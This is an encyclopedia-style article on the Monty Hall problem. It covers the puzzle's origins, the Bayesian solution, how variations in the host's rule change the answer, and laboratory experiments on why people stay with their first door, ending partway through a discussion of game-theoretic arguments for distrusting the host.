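# Monty Hall experiments: how people revise their beliefs after the host opens a door, and how those beliefs are measured

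## The three-door problem and the correct revision of belief

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle about a game with three closed doors, one of which hides a prize. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors to show that the prize is not there, then lets the player keep the first door or switch to the remaining closed one. Under the usual rules, switching wins two times in three. The puzzle is named after the host of the American television show *Let's Make a Deal*. Psychologists and economists have used it in the laboratory since the 1990s because the player has to revise a belief on a single piece of evidence, and a few lines of arithmetic give the correct revised belief.

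### Where the puzzle comes from

The problem is older than its game-show form. In 1959 Martin Gardner published a puzzle in his *Scientific American* mathematical games column about three prisoners, one of whom will be pardoned while the other two die. Prisoner A persuades the warden, who knows the outcome, to name one of the other two who will die. The warden names B. Prisoner A now thinks his chance of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, since only he and C are left. In fact it is still 1/3, and C's chance has risen to 2/3. Prisoner A corresponds to the door the player picked, the pardon corresponds to the prize, and the warden's naming of B corresponds to the host's opening of a door.

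Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem*, treats the three prisoners problem as equivalent to the version of the three-door problem about the chance of winning once the host has opened a particular door. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, noted that prisoner A has nothing to decide, so the solver estimates a probability, whereas the player in the door game makes a choice.

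Steve Selvin, a biostatistician at Berkeley, moved the puzzle to the game show in a February 1975 letter to *The American Statistician*, with a set of keys in one of three boxes. Several correspondents told him his answer was wrong. Selvin replied that August with a formal proof in *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975), and reported that Monty Hall had also written to him. Hall agreed that the contestant's chance stays at one in three after an empty box is opened, but added that on the real show the contestant could not exchange boxes at that point.

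The puzzle became famous when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about it in *Parade* magazine on 9 September 1990 and advised switching. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), a front-page article in *The New York Times*, reported her estimate that she had received 10,000 letters in response, most of them disagreeing and close to 1,000 of them from people with doctorates. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, wrote to her that the opened door raises the probability of each remaining choice to 1/2, but later apologised. Vos Savant asked school classes to play the game with paper cups and a penny. As many as 50,000 students did so, according to *Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, and almost all of their tallies favoured switching.

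### The host's rule

In the question that vos Savant printed, the player picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The question describes only this one round, but the answer depends on what the host would have done in other circumstances. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Fallis and Lewis, 2026) lists what the wording omits: how likely each door was to hide the car at the start, whether the host had to open a losing door, how he chooses when both unpicked doors are losers, and whether he had to offer the switch. Fallis and Lewis think most readers fill these gaps in the intended way. Vos Savant thought so too. She conceded the ambiguity to Tierney but said her critics had never raised it.

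The standard game closes all the gaps:

1. The prize is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors.
2. After the player picks, the host always opens one of the other two doors, and never the one with the prize.
3. If neither of those two doors hides the prize, he chooses between them at random.
4. He always offers the player the switch.

The host can always obey the second rule, because at least one of the two unpicked doors must be a losing door. The player also has to know the rules, because the correct belief depends on what the player knows. How much of this the subjects of an experiment know is a separate question.

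### Bayes' rule for the standard game

The prior is the probability the player gives to each door before the host opens one, which here is 1/3. The likelihood is the probability that the host opens a particular door if the prize is behind a given door. The posterior is the probability the player gives to each door after seeing which one the host opened. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each door's prior by its likelihood, then dividing each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

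Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the prize is behind door 1, the host chooses at random between doors 2 and 3, so the likelihood that he opens door 3 is 1/2. If the prize is behind door 2, the likelihood is 1, because he may not open the player's door or reveal the prize. If the prize is behind door 3, the likelihood is 0.

| Prize behind | Prior | Likelihood of the host opening door 3 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
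|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (picked) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 (opened) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the last column. Counting games gives the same answer. If the player picks door 1 in 600 games, the prize is behind each door about 200 times. The host opens door 3 in about 100 of the games with the prize behind door 1 and in all of the games with the prize behind door 2. The host therefore opens door 3 in about 300 games, and switching wins about 200 of them.

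Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are proportional to the likelihoods. Rosenthal (2005), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, calls this the Proportionality Principle and uses it to solve every version of the game. Most people go wrong by ruling out door 3 and leaving doors 1 and 2 equally likely, at 1/2 each, which ignores how the player learned that door 3 was a loser. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, attributes the mistake to a habit of treating events as independent, when the host's choice of door depends on both the player's pick and the location of the prize. According to Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, people may know that the evidence is more probable if one hypothesis is true and still not raise their probability for that hypothesis.

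### A host who prefers one door

The third rule, that the host chooses at random when he can, looks like a technicality. It is needed for the figure of 1/3, though not for the advice to switch. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 1. The other likelihoods do not change, so

posterior of door 1 = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

and the posterior of door 2 is 1/(1 + q). With q = 1/2 the formula gives 1/3, the standard answer. With q = 0 the host avoids door 3 whenever he can, so when he does open it the prize must be behind door 2. With q = 1 he opens door 3 whenever he can, and seeing it open leaves the two closed doors level.

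| q | Posterior of door 1 if door 3 opens | Posterior of door 1 if door 2 opens | Chance that the host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 | 5/12 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 | 7/12 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |

No value of q makes staying the better choice. Staying beats switching only if the posterior of door 1 is above 1/2, which is impossible because it would require q to exceed 1. At worst, the two choices are equally good. In each row, the average of the two posteriors for door 1, weighted by how often the host opens each door, is 1/3. A player who always switches therefore wins 2/3 of all games whatever the host's preference, although the chance of winning a particular game by switching can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

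The probability of door 1 must stay at 1/3 only if the host has no preference between doors 2 and 3, because only then do both possible openings affect it equally. Many textbooks instead argue that it must stay at 1/3 because the host was certain to reveal a losing door, so his doing so gives no information about door 1. Fallis and Lewis object that a host with q = 1 is also certain to reveal a losing door, yet the posterior of door 1 rises to 1/2 when he opens door 3. The textbook argument leaves out the information given by which door he opened.

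Gill sees little reason for the player to worry about the probability given a particular opened door, since the player does not know the host's habits. Gill prefers to treat the puzzle as a game in which picking at random and then always switching guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Gill is right that q does not affect whether the player should switch, but it does affect the probability a subject should state. A subject who had reason to believe that the host favoured door 3 could correctly answer 2/5 or 1/2. A subject with no such reason has equal grounds to suspect a bias towards door 2 or door 3, so they should expect q to be 1/2 on average and answer 1/3.

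The guarantee that switching never lowers the chance of winning also depends on equal priors. Fallis and Lewis give a case in which doors 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15, and the host picks at random when he can open either of two doors. If the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, multiplying each prior by the probability that the host opens door 3 gives 1/6 for door 1 and 2/15 for door 2, so staying wins with probability 5/9. An experimenter who calls staying an error is therefore assuming something about the subject's prior as well as about the host.

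### Two hosts for whom the advice fails

The host may instead pick one of the other two doors at random, without regard to the prize, and happen to reveal a loser. The player has picked door 1 and sees door 3 open, exactly as before. The chance of this is 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1, and also 1/2 if it is behind door 2, since the host could then have opened door 2 and exposed the prize. Because these likelihoods are equal, each closed door has a posterior probability of 1/2. Over 600 games, this host reveals the prize in about 200, and staying and switching each win about 200 of the other 400. Rosenthal gets the same result for a host who slips on a banana peel and knocks a door open.

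The player sees the same thing in both games. In the standard game, the host may not open the prize door, so he must open door 3 when the prize is behind door 2. A host who opens doors at random is under no such constraint, so equal odds are the correct belief in that game.

A third kind of host opens a door and offers the switch only when the player's first pick was right. The likelihood of seeing door 3 open is then 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1 and 0 if it is behind door 2, so the posterior probability of door 1 is 1 and staying always wins.

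Hall played this host for Tierney at his dining table in Beverly Hills, using miniature cardboard doors. He first followed the standard rule, and Tierney won four cars in ten rounds of staying and eight in ten rounds of switching. Hall then reread vos Savant's column and noticed that it did not require him to offer the switch. In the next ten rounds, when Tierney picked a goat, Hall opened that door at once and gave him the goat. When Tierney picked the car, Hall opened another door and let him switch. In one of these rounds he offered Tierney up to $5,000 in cash not to switch, which made switching look more attractive. Tierney got a goat in all ten rounds. Hall said this was within the rules of the real show, where he could withhold the offer and usually did.

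Mueser and Granberg cover all these hosts with one formula. Write p1 and p2 for the priors of doors 1 and 2, and p13 and p23 for the probabilities that the host opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 1 or door 2. Once door 3 has opened on a loser, staying wins with probability

p1 × p13 / (p1 × p13 + p2 × p23)

With equal priors, the revised belief depends only on the ratio of p13 to p23. This ratio is 1 to 2 in the standard game, 1 to 1 for the blind host, and 1 to 0 for the host who makes the offer only after a right first pick. In an intermediate case, the host always opens a door after a right pick but only half the time after a wrong one. Both likelihoods are then 1/2, and the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. Moderate suspicion of the host is therefore enough to make 1/2 the correct answer.

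### What people do instead

Experiments on the standard game have repeatedly found that most subjects keep their first door, and that most say staying and switching are equally likely to win. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, a systematic review by Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), cites cross-cultural research in which between 79% and 87% of people kept their first door.

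Staying with the first door and believing that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize are both wrong under the standard rules, though each would be right with some other host. The equal-odds belief also doesn't explain why people stay. Someone who gives each closed door a probability of 1/2 expects to lose nothing by switching. If people with this belief chose by coin toss, about half would switch, but far fewer do. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, describe two influences on the choice, a mistaken intuition that the final probabilities are equal and a preference for the door the player chose first.

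## The basic experiment: Granberg and Brown, and Friedman

Two studies from the 1990s set the pattern for later experiments. Granberg and Brown (1995), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma*, gave subjects the puzzle as a single question and also had subjects play it about 50 times in a row on a computer. Friedman (1998), in *Monty Hall's three doors*, made it a card game for money and tested whether several changes to the conditions would stop people from making the mistake of not switching doors. He suspected that people make this mistake mainly because the task is new to them.

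Borhani and Green (2018), in *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias*, report that about 90% of subjects in the early studies gave the biased response at first, and roughly half still gave it after many repetitions. Other experimenters have found initial rates close to 90%, but the rate after repetition is harder to establish.

### The question put once

In the one-shot form, participants are given only a description of the game and answer once, to stay or to switch, so the wording of the description matters a great deal. According to Mueser and Granberg, the wording used by Granberg and Brown and by Friedman made clear that the host had to open a losing door, while vos Savant's did not.

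Mueser and Granberg later wrote their own short wording of the problem. A thoroughly honest host has put a car behind one door and goats behind the other two, and the player has no way to tell the doors apart. Before the player picks a door, the host announces that he will open one of the others to reveal a goat and then let the player stay or switch. The player picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The host commits to the offer before the pick, so he can't be making it because the player chose the car. The wording doesn't specify how the host chooses which door to open when both hide goats, but that doesn't affect whether to switch.

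They gave this and other versions to 328 undergraduates, who took part for course credit. Of those who got this version first, 19% switched. No money depended on the answer and nobody learned whether it was right, but the figure is within the range that Granberg and Brown, Friedman and others had reported. So people tend to stay even without real stakes, and the lack of stakes does not seem to be the reason they stay. Having seen the puzzle before did not help much either. About 9% of the students said they had heard or read of it or something similar. Five of these got this version first, and only two of the five answered that switching was best.

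Almost all of Granberg and Brown's subjects said they would stay with their first door, yet they put their chance of winning at 50%, which gives no reason to prefer staying. Southern, Stagner Bodily and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions and Probabilities*, list this study alongside several later ones in which subjects reported equal probabilities and still clearly preferred their first door.

### Fifty rounds on a computer

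A subject who answers only once cannot find out that the answer is wrong, but over repeated rounds a subject can learn that switching wins more often without understanding why. The standard game suits this kind of learning because each round shows whether each choice would have won. Only two doors are still closed at the end, so a subject who stays and loses knows that switching would have won.

How much the subject stands to gain follows from the rules. If a subject switches in a share s of the rounds, and does so without regard to anything that predicts the prize, the chance of winning a round is

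s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3 = (1 + s)/3

| Share of rounds in which the subject switches | Expected wins in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 18.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 25.0 |
| 2 in 3 | 27.8 |
| All | 33.3 |

Over a few rounds, chance can hide the advantage of switching. In ten rounds, staying would win more often than switching about 8% of the time, and the two would tie about 14% of the time. After 50 rounds, the chance that staying is tied or ahead is about 1%. So almost everyone who finished Granberg and Brown's game had seen results that favoured switching, whether or not they kept count.

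Switching became more common over the rounds, but later writers describe the rise differently. Southern and colleagues write that Granberg and Brown's subjects began to level off after about 20 rounds, when they were switching roughly two-thirds of the time. The experiment is also cited as evidence that few people switch reliably even after 50 rounds. In 1999, Granberg and Mueser summarized the 1995 experiment together with Granberg's 1998 follow-up with Dorr. They report evidence of learning but write that many subjects kept to their first choice even after many trials, and they do not mention a plateau.

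These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some describe group averages and others describe individuals. An average switching rate of two-thirds can come from subjects who each switch in about two rounds out of three. Psychologists call this probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as it wins instead of always choosing the likelier winner. The same average can come from a group in which two-thirds of the subjects always switch and the rest never do.

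The one half reported by Borhani and Green is harder to reconcile with a plateau at two-thirds. If half of the subjects had never switched, the average switching rate could not have exceeded 1/2, even if the others always switched. Borhani and Green's figure also covers Friedman's subjects, which may account for some of the difference. The safest reading is that the average rose well above where it began, while many individuals never settled on switching. The two-thirds figure comes from Southern and colleagues, and Granberg's summary neither confirms nor contradicts it.

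Some of the rise in switching may not come from learning from results. Mueser and Granberg's students answered several puzzles in a row with no feedback, and they were still much less likely to switch on the first puzzle than on the later ones. This comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because most of the later puzzles added a remark about whether the host wanted the player to win. Mueser and Granberg had no single explanation for the effect. But some people may try the other door because they have already kept the first one once, and a computer game of 50 rounds gives them many chances to do so.

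### Regret and the first choice

Granberg and Brown used regret to explain why people who think the doors are equally likely to win so regularly keep the first one. People say that they would regret a loss more if they had switched than if they had stayed, a finding that Tubau and colleagues trace to Granberg and Brown's study among others. A player who stays with a losing door has only failed to find the prize, but one who switches away from the winning door had the prize and gave it up, and can easily imagine having stayed. Psychologists call such thoughts about how things might have gone counterfactual thinking.

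Subjects therefore see nothing to gain by switching, because they believe the closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. They stay with their first door because they expect to regret switching if they lose. Southern and colleagues point out that anticipated regret can explain a preference between two options that a subject thinks equally good, but not why subjects misjudge the odds.

An example shows how much the explanation depends on the mistaken belief. Suppose the prize is worth $10 and losing by switching feels $2 worse than losing by staying. A subject who gives each door a probability of 1/2 values staying at $5 and switching at $4 ($5 less half of $2), and so stays. A subject who knows that switching wins two times in three values switching at about $6.00 and staying at $3.33, and so switches. For this subject to stay, losing by switching would have to feel more than $10 worse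 than losing by staying.

Practice also has to overcome regret. Switching loses one round in three, so a subject who switched in all 50 rounds would lose after switching, the more painful kind of loss, about 17 times. After a few of these losses, a subject can drift back to staying even while the overall results favour switching. This may partly explain why the effect of repetition is so uneven, though Granberg and Brown's figures for regret concern how people feel about a loss, not what they do in the next round.

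### Friedman's card game

Friedman used cards instead of doors. In each round, the subject picked one of three cards, the experimenter turned over a losing card from the other two, and the subject either kept the first card or switched to the remaining one. Subjects earned money when their final card was the winning one. Again, only about one subject in ten switched on the first decision.

Granberg and Brown explained staying by regret, whereas Friedman thought people stayed because they were in an unfamiliar environment and had not yet learned what works. To test this, he needed to measure how much evidence each subject had seen. In 1998 he introduced a measure called Switchbonus, which James, Friedman and colleagues describe in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (2018). After every round, it adds what switching would have earned and subtracts what staying would have earned. If switching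 would have won two of the first three rounds and staying one, and each win is worth a point, the tally is +1. Because the prize is placed at random, subjects who have played the same number of rounds can have quite different tallies, which makes it possible to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of time.

Friedman's subjects switched more often as the game went on, and measures of this kind did not account for the whole increase. This is hard to explain by learning from feedback alone, and it agrees with what Mueser and Granberg saw in students who had no feedback.

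James and colleagues used the same tally 20 years later with 77 students, who each played 30 rounds. They estimated that each additional point in favour of switching raised the chance of a switch by about 1.3 percentage points. After ten rounds switching leads by 3.3 points on average, which would raise the chance of a switch by only about four percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in only one of their two estimates. Both estimates pool ten variants of the game, some of which made the right choice much easier to see, so they apply only loosely to the 1998 card game. Still, they suggest that accumulated results have a weak effect on people's choices.

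In later variations, Friedman tried to help subjects learn by raising the incentives, having them keep a record of their results, giving them advice, or having them compare always switching with always staying. Each variation tested a different possible reason for the poor results in the first runs.

People have more reason to avoid a mistake when more money is at stake. In the ordinary game, staying costs little. A win in the 2018 experiment paid 70 cents, so staying cost an average of about 23 cents a round, and subjects may not have bothered to think about it. Tubau and colleagues list higher incentives among the changes that raise switching, at least for some people. In *Learning to open Monty Hall's doors*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied Friedman's game and found that the size of the incentive, a student's ability and contact with other players all affected both first choices and later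 learning.

Record keeping and comparing policies help with memory and attention. Without a record, a subject has to notice the difference between 1/3 and 2/3 across scattered wins and losses, whereas a written record sets the results side by side. But a record is not enough by itself. James and colleagues gave every subject a record sheet like Friedman's, decided the winning colour by rolling a die under an opaque cup in front of the subject, and disclosed every roll by the end of the round. In their version of the original game, subjects still switched in only 44.6% of rounds.

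Advice gives subjects more than the other treatments do, because it can include an argument that the results alone do not contain. It also makes switching harder to interpret, since a subject who switches after being advised to may have revised a belief about the doors or may simply trust the adviser.

Friedman concluded from these results that people's tendency to stay was a "pseudo-anomaly", meaning temporary behaviour that looks like a lasting failure of reason only because the experimenter stops too soon. He held that it would diminish or disappear under conditions that let people learn. Mueser and Granberg thought the mistakes would probably subside with enough time and training, but said it was unclear what it would take to get thoroughly rational choices.

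Later evidence supports part of the claim. Borhani and Green report that some treatments reduce the share of biased responses, though not dramatically. In the 2018 experiment, 14 subjects began with ten rounds of the original game and switched in 38.6% of them. They then played ten rounds of a different variant, returned to the original, and switched in 37.9%. Thirteen others, who played the original game only after ten rounds of something else, switched in 58.5%. The groups are small, but ten rounds with money, full feedback and a written record produced no lasting increase in switching among the 14 who started with the original. When the person running the game told subjects that switching would win if the prize was in either of the two places they had not picked, the switch rate rose above 80%, with no gradual improvement. This removes most of the anomaly by changing how subjects see the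 choice, whereas Friedman's claim was about what people learn from repeated play.

Friedman also suggested that people may be cautious at first because it is often wise to refuse a trade with someone who knows more than you do, and the host knows where the prize is. They may carry this rule of thumb into a game where it does not apply. James and colleagues compared two variants that differed only in whether the person offering the switch already knew the winning colour. Subjects switched in 86.5% of rounds when that person knew and in 77.6% when he did not, the opposite of what wariness predicts. But both variants used the simplified offer just described, so the result is weaker evidence about the usual game, in which the host uses his knowledge to open a door.

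### The same answer in four countries

Both studies used American subjects. The puzzle comes from an American programme on which Monty Hall could withhold the offer to switch, so people who knew the programme might have learned to distrust the offer. Granberg (1999), in *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma*, put the problem to students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States. Students in every country tended to stay when they should have switched, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The range that Saenen and colleagues cite, 79% to 87% keeping their first door, comes from this comparison.

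Familiarity with the programme is a poor explanation for such similar rates among students in four countries. The comparison does not rule out a general suspicion of people who know more than you do, which might be equally common everywhere. It also does not show that the populations of the four countries behave alike, because the participants were all students.

Granberg also included cases in which staying was the correct choice, and students tended to stay in those too. If they had been weighing the odds correctly, they would have stayed in those cases and switched in the cases where switching was better. They mostly stayed in both, as one would expect if they were treating their first pick as a default.

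### What the experimenters recorded and took for granted

In both designs, the main data are each subject's decision to stay or switch in every round and the position of the prize. From these, an experimenter can calculate the switch rate, how it changes over the rounds, and how much evidence each subject had seen. Granberg and Brown also asked subjects about probability and regret. The experimenter has to infer anything else about the subjects' state of mind.

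Both studies assumed that subjects who had read the host's rule also believed it and used it. They assumed a prior of 1/3 for each door without measuring it in each subject. They also assumed that subjects cared only about winning, although Granberg and Brown's own explanation is that subjects care about how they lose as well. Because more than one belief is compatible with staying, the switch rate alone doesn't establish what subjects thought.

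Experiments with repeated play also depend on subjects taking the results as evidence about the game as described, which they may not do. Tubau and colleagues report an experiment in which people who eventually noticed that switching won more often tended to conclude that the computer program was biased towards it, and went on believing that the two choices had equal chances. Subjects can therefore learn to switch without revising that belief. They have less room to suspect bias when a die is rolled in front of them than when a program runs the game.

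In both designs the player first picks a door, and this complicates the results more than any other feature. Subjects may keep that door because they failed to work out the odds or because they are reluctant to change their minds, and the decision is the same either way. Borhani and Green give an example with no first pick. A car's fuel gauge can show only "Full" or "Empty". It always shows "Empty" when the tank is less than 30% full and "Full" when it is more than 70% full, and it may show either in between. A driver who thought every level equally likely sees "Empty". People who only cross off the levels that the reading rules out get 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, for the chance that the tank is below 30%. If the gauge is equally likely to show either reading in the middle range, the correct answer is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 3/5.

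The error is the same as in the door game. But the driver has no earlier choice to regret giving up, so a wrong answer can only come from the reasoning. With doors or cards, the stay rate combines the effects of faulty reasoning and regret.

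## What subjects are told, and believe, about the host

Besides faulty reasoning and fear of regret, a subject may stay because they reason correctly from a mistaken belief about how the host behaves. Staying, or giving each closed door a probability of 1/2, is an error only if the subject believes the host's rule, and subjects may read the rule without believing it. People who raise this point, called the protocol objection, are questioning the experiment's procedure, in particular what subjects read about the host and whether they believed it.

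### Four beliefs behind the standard answer

A subject who reaches the standard answer believes that the prize is equally likely to be behind any door, that the host knows where it is, that he must open a losing door the player did not pick, and that he always offers the switch. The table shows other beliefs a sensible person might hold, and what each implies once door 3 is opened and has no prize behind it.

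| Belief the subject lacks | What the subject might think instead | Chance that the first door wins | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doors equally likely | My first pick has a 1/2 chance, the others 1/4 each | 1/2 | Either |
| The host knows | He opened one of the other doors blindly | 1/2 | Either |
| He must open a losing, unpicked door | He opened one of all three doors at random | 1/2 | Either |
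| He always offers the switch | He offers it only to lure a winner away | 1 | Stay |
| He always offers the switch | He offers it only to rescue a loser | 0 | Switch |

The table leaves out how the host chooses between two losing doors because, when the prize is equally likely to be behind each door, his way of choosing can't make staying better than switching.

A subject who thinks the host opened a door blindly has good reason to say 1/2, but no reason to prefer the first door. Staying makes sense only if the subject distrusts the offer or is very confident in the first pick. If the subject gives the first door a prior of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, and the host avoids the prize and chooses at random when he can open either door, the first door's chance is still only 0.4 after door 3 opens. Staying is then right only if the prior was above 1/2, which is high for one of three identical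 doors. Up to half of the students who explained their choice to Mueser and Granberg wrote something like "my first choice is usually right".

### The loophole in vos Savant's question

The question that vos Savant printed supplied only one of these four beliefs, the one about the host's knowledge. Rix (2015), in *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong*, published in the magazine *Mathematics Today*, points out that vos Savant's reply added the condition that the host always avoids the door with the prize. Even with that condition, the host could still choose when to offer the switch.

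Hall used this gap in the ten rounds he won against Tierney. He explained that he had raised his cash offers for not switching because the more he offered, the more Tierney believed the car was behind door 2. Tierney was right to look for information in the host's behaviour, but Hall was using that behaviour to mislead him.

Gardner and the statistician Persi Diaconis, who had both written about the puzzle, told Tierney they had noticed the same loophole. Gardner suggested that the host promise ahead of time to open another door and then offer the switch. Diaconis said that, strictly, nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. Hall advised switching if the host is required to make the offer, and otherwise to beware, because "It all depends on his mood."

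Hall also told Tierney that contestants on the show believed the odds on their own door had risen to 1 in 2, and so hated to give it up however much money he offered. This is one man's recollection, but it counts against the idea that the equal-odds belief comes from distrust of the host. By Hall's account, contestants had good reason to distrust him, but they stayed because of the odds.

Subjects could not learn the host's rule by remembering the programme. Mueser and Granberg watched a dozen recordings and found that Hall offered the chance to switch only some of the time. Rix writes that the game never appeared on the show in this form. Bazerman and Chugh (2005) say in *Bounded Awareness* that there are no clear data on the rule Hall followed.

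In 1991, vos Savant defended her wording, arguing that nothing in it gave a reader significant reason to see the host as more than "an agent of chance who always opens a losing door". Fallis and Lewis add that the conventions of puzzles may lead readers to assume that what happens in the story happens every time, and that possibilities are equally likely unless someone says otherwise. Mueser and Granberg examined more than 1,000 of the letters vos Savant received and found very few whose writers fully grasped why the host's rule matters, which supports the view that her critics were not objecting to a gap in the rules. But people can act on a suspicion they cannot put into words, and Mueser and Granberg designed their experiment to look for this.

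### Changing the rule and the host's motives

Each student answered questions about one of three games. The Standard version uses the wording from the previous section, in which the host commits himself before the first pick. In the Ambiguous version he makes no promise. The student picks door 1, and the host shows a goat behind door 3 and only then mentions a final choice. In the Random version he announces that he will open one of the three doors at random, then opens door 3 and reveals a goat. A student who reasons correctly should switch in the Standard version and be indifferent in the Random one. In the Ambiguous version any answer is defensible.

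On the first question, 11% of students switched in the Ambiguous version and 18% in the Random version, compared with 19% in the Standard version. These differences are not statistically significant. Rix, who had run no experiments, suspected that fewer people would go wrong if they were told the assumptions. The difference between the Ambiguous and Standard versions is in the direction Rix expected, but with about 54 students per version, the true effect on switching could be anything from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 20. Even a 20-point rise would leave most people staying with their original door.

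Mueser and Granberg then told the same students what the host wanted. In one question he wanted to save the network money by making a win less likely, and in another he wanted the player to win. In later questions he also offered an extra $100 for switching. The money, like the car, was hypothetical. The table shows the percentage of students who switched.

| Version | Hostile host | Friendly host | Hostile host offering $100 | Friendly host offering $100 |
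|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 28% | 56% | 78% |
| Ambiguous | 11% | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| Random | 27% | 29% | 46% | 79% |

The host's motive should matter only if he is free to act on it, and the students' answers fit this. His motive made almost no difference when he had promised what he would do, but when he had promised nothing, nearly three times as many students switched for a friendly host as for a hostile one. The $100 was never part of the announced rule, so even in the Standard version the offer could be a hint or a trap. With the offer, his motive mattered in all three versions. When a hostile host offered the $100, up to a third of the students who explained their answers said the offer itself showed that switching would lose.

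Mueser and Granberg suggest that about 70% of people stay in every version, 10% switch in every version, and 20% take the host's rule and motives into account. They estimated these shares by comparing separate groups, because each student saw only one version of the rule. They also argue that the host's motive affects people's choices even when it doesn't affect their stated probabilities. In the Ambiguous version, among students who gave the two doors equal chances, 8% switched with a hostile host and 15% with a friendly one. That is only about three students and six students, too few to settle whether the motive affected their choices.

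The results give the protocol objection some support where the rule is vague, but much less where it is explicit. Subjects who did not believe the Standard host's promise should have been warier when told that he was trying to save the network money, but 32% switched with this host and 28% with the friendly one. Mueser and Granberg described the host as thoroughly honest in every version, which may have removed some distrust that subjects would feel elsewhere.

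### One host who always opens, one who sets a trap

In *Overcoming Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments*, Idson, Chugh and colleagues (2004) described two hosts of a three-box game to the same 95 students, recruited at Harvard and MIT. One host "will definitely" open an empty box that the player did not choose and offer a trade. The other, whom they call "Mean Monty", "may" do so, and decides with the aim of minimising the player's chance of winning the prize. For each host, subjects read that a student had picked a box, seen an empty one opened and been offered a trade, and they had to say whether that student should switch to have the best chance of winning. The student should switch with the first host but not with Mean Monty, who would make the offer only to a player whose box held the prize.

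Of the 46 students who read the two problems one after the other, 45.6% were right about the host who always opens and 78.3% about Mean Monty. The other 49 read the problems side by side and wrote down the differences before answering. Of these, 46.9% were right about the host who always opens and 93.9% about Mean Monty.

Anyone who always stays will be right about Mean Monty, so high scores on him may not reflect an understanding of strategy. Idson and colleagues also report that 35.8% of the 95 students were right about both hosts, and one can use their percentages to work out how everyone answered.

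| Answers | Students |
|---|---|
| Stay with both hosts | 48 |
| Switch with the host who always opens, stay with Mean Monty | 34 |
| Switch with both hosts | 10 |
| Stay with the host who always opens, switch with Mean Monty | 3 |

About half the students said to stay whatever the host's rule was, and they gave 48 of the 82 correct answers about Mean Monty. Just over a third changed their answer in the right direction. That is more than the 20% Mueser and Granberg estimated, which is not surprising, since these students saw the two rules together and half had to compare them. They were also advising somebody else, so they had no first pick of their own to defend.

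Seeing the problems side by side improved performance almost only on Mean Monty, where the right answer is the one most people give anyway. On the standard game, the two groups differed by about one percentage point. The comparison therefore helped less than later accounts imply. Saenen and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that it improves performance on the dilemma.

Idson and colleagues used the boxes to train students for another problem, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only bids above that value, so acceptance is bad news for the buyer, much as Mean Monty's offer is bad news for a player tempted to switch. Half of the students who had been right about both hosts solved the company problem, compared with 28% of the rest. This could reflect a general skill in thinking about what the other side knows, though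 the stronger students may have done better on everything.

### The case for distrust

Mueser and Granberg use game theory to argue for staying. Suppose the host wants the player to lose and can choose when to open a door. If the player is ever willing to switch, the host does best to offer the switch only when the first pick was right, so that switching always loses. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the player therefore always stays, and the host opens a given door at least as often when the first pick was right as when it was wrong. Most people have met opponents like this. Barry Nalebuff, an economist who wrote about the puzzle in the 1980s, recalled the father in *Guys and Dolls* who warns his son never to bet against a stranger who promises that the jack of spades will squirt cider in his ear.

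Enßlin and Westerkamp (2018), in *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem*, argue that intuition is right about real game shows. In their model, the host is in an evil mood with probability p. An evil host opens another door only if the player has picked the car. Otherwise he opens the player's own door, ending the game. A fair host follows the standard rule. A player who always stays wins one game in three whatever the host does, whereas a player who always switches wins only when the host is fair and the first pick was wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × 2/3. Once the host has opened another door, the probability that the car is behind the player's first door is 1/(3 − 2p).

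| Chance that the host is evil | Games won by always switching | Chance of evil, once another door opens | Chance of the first door, once another door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 2/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

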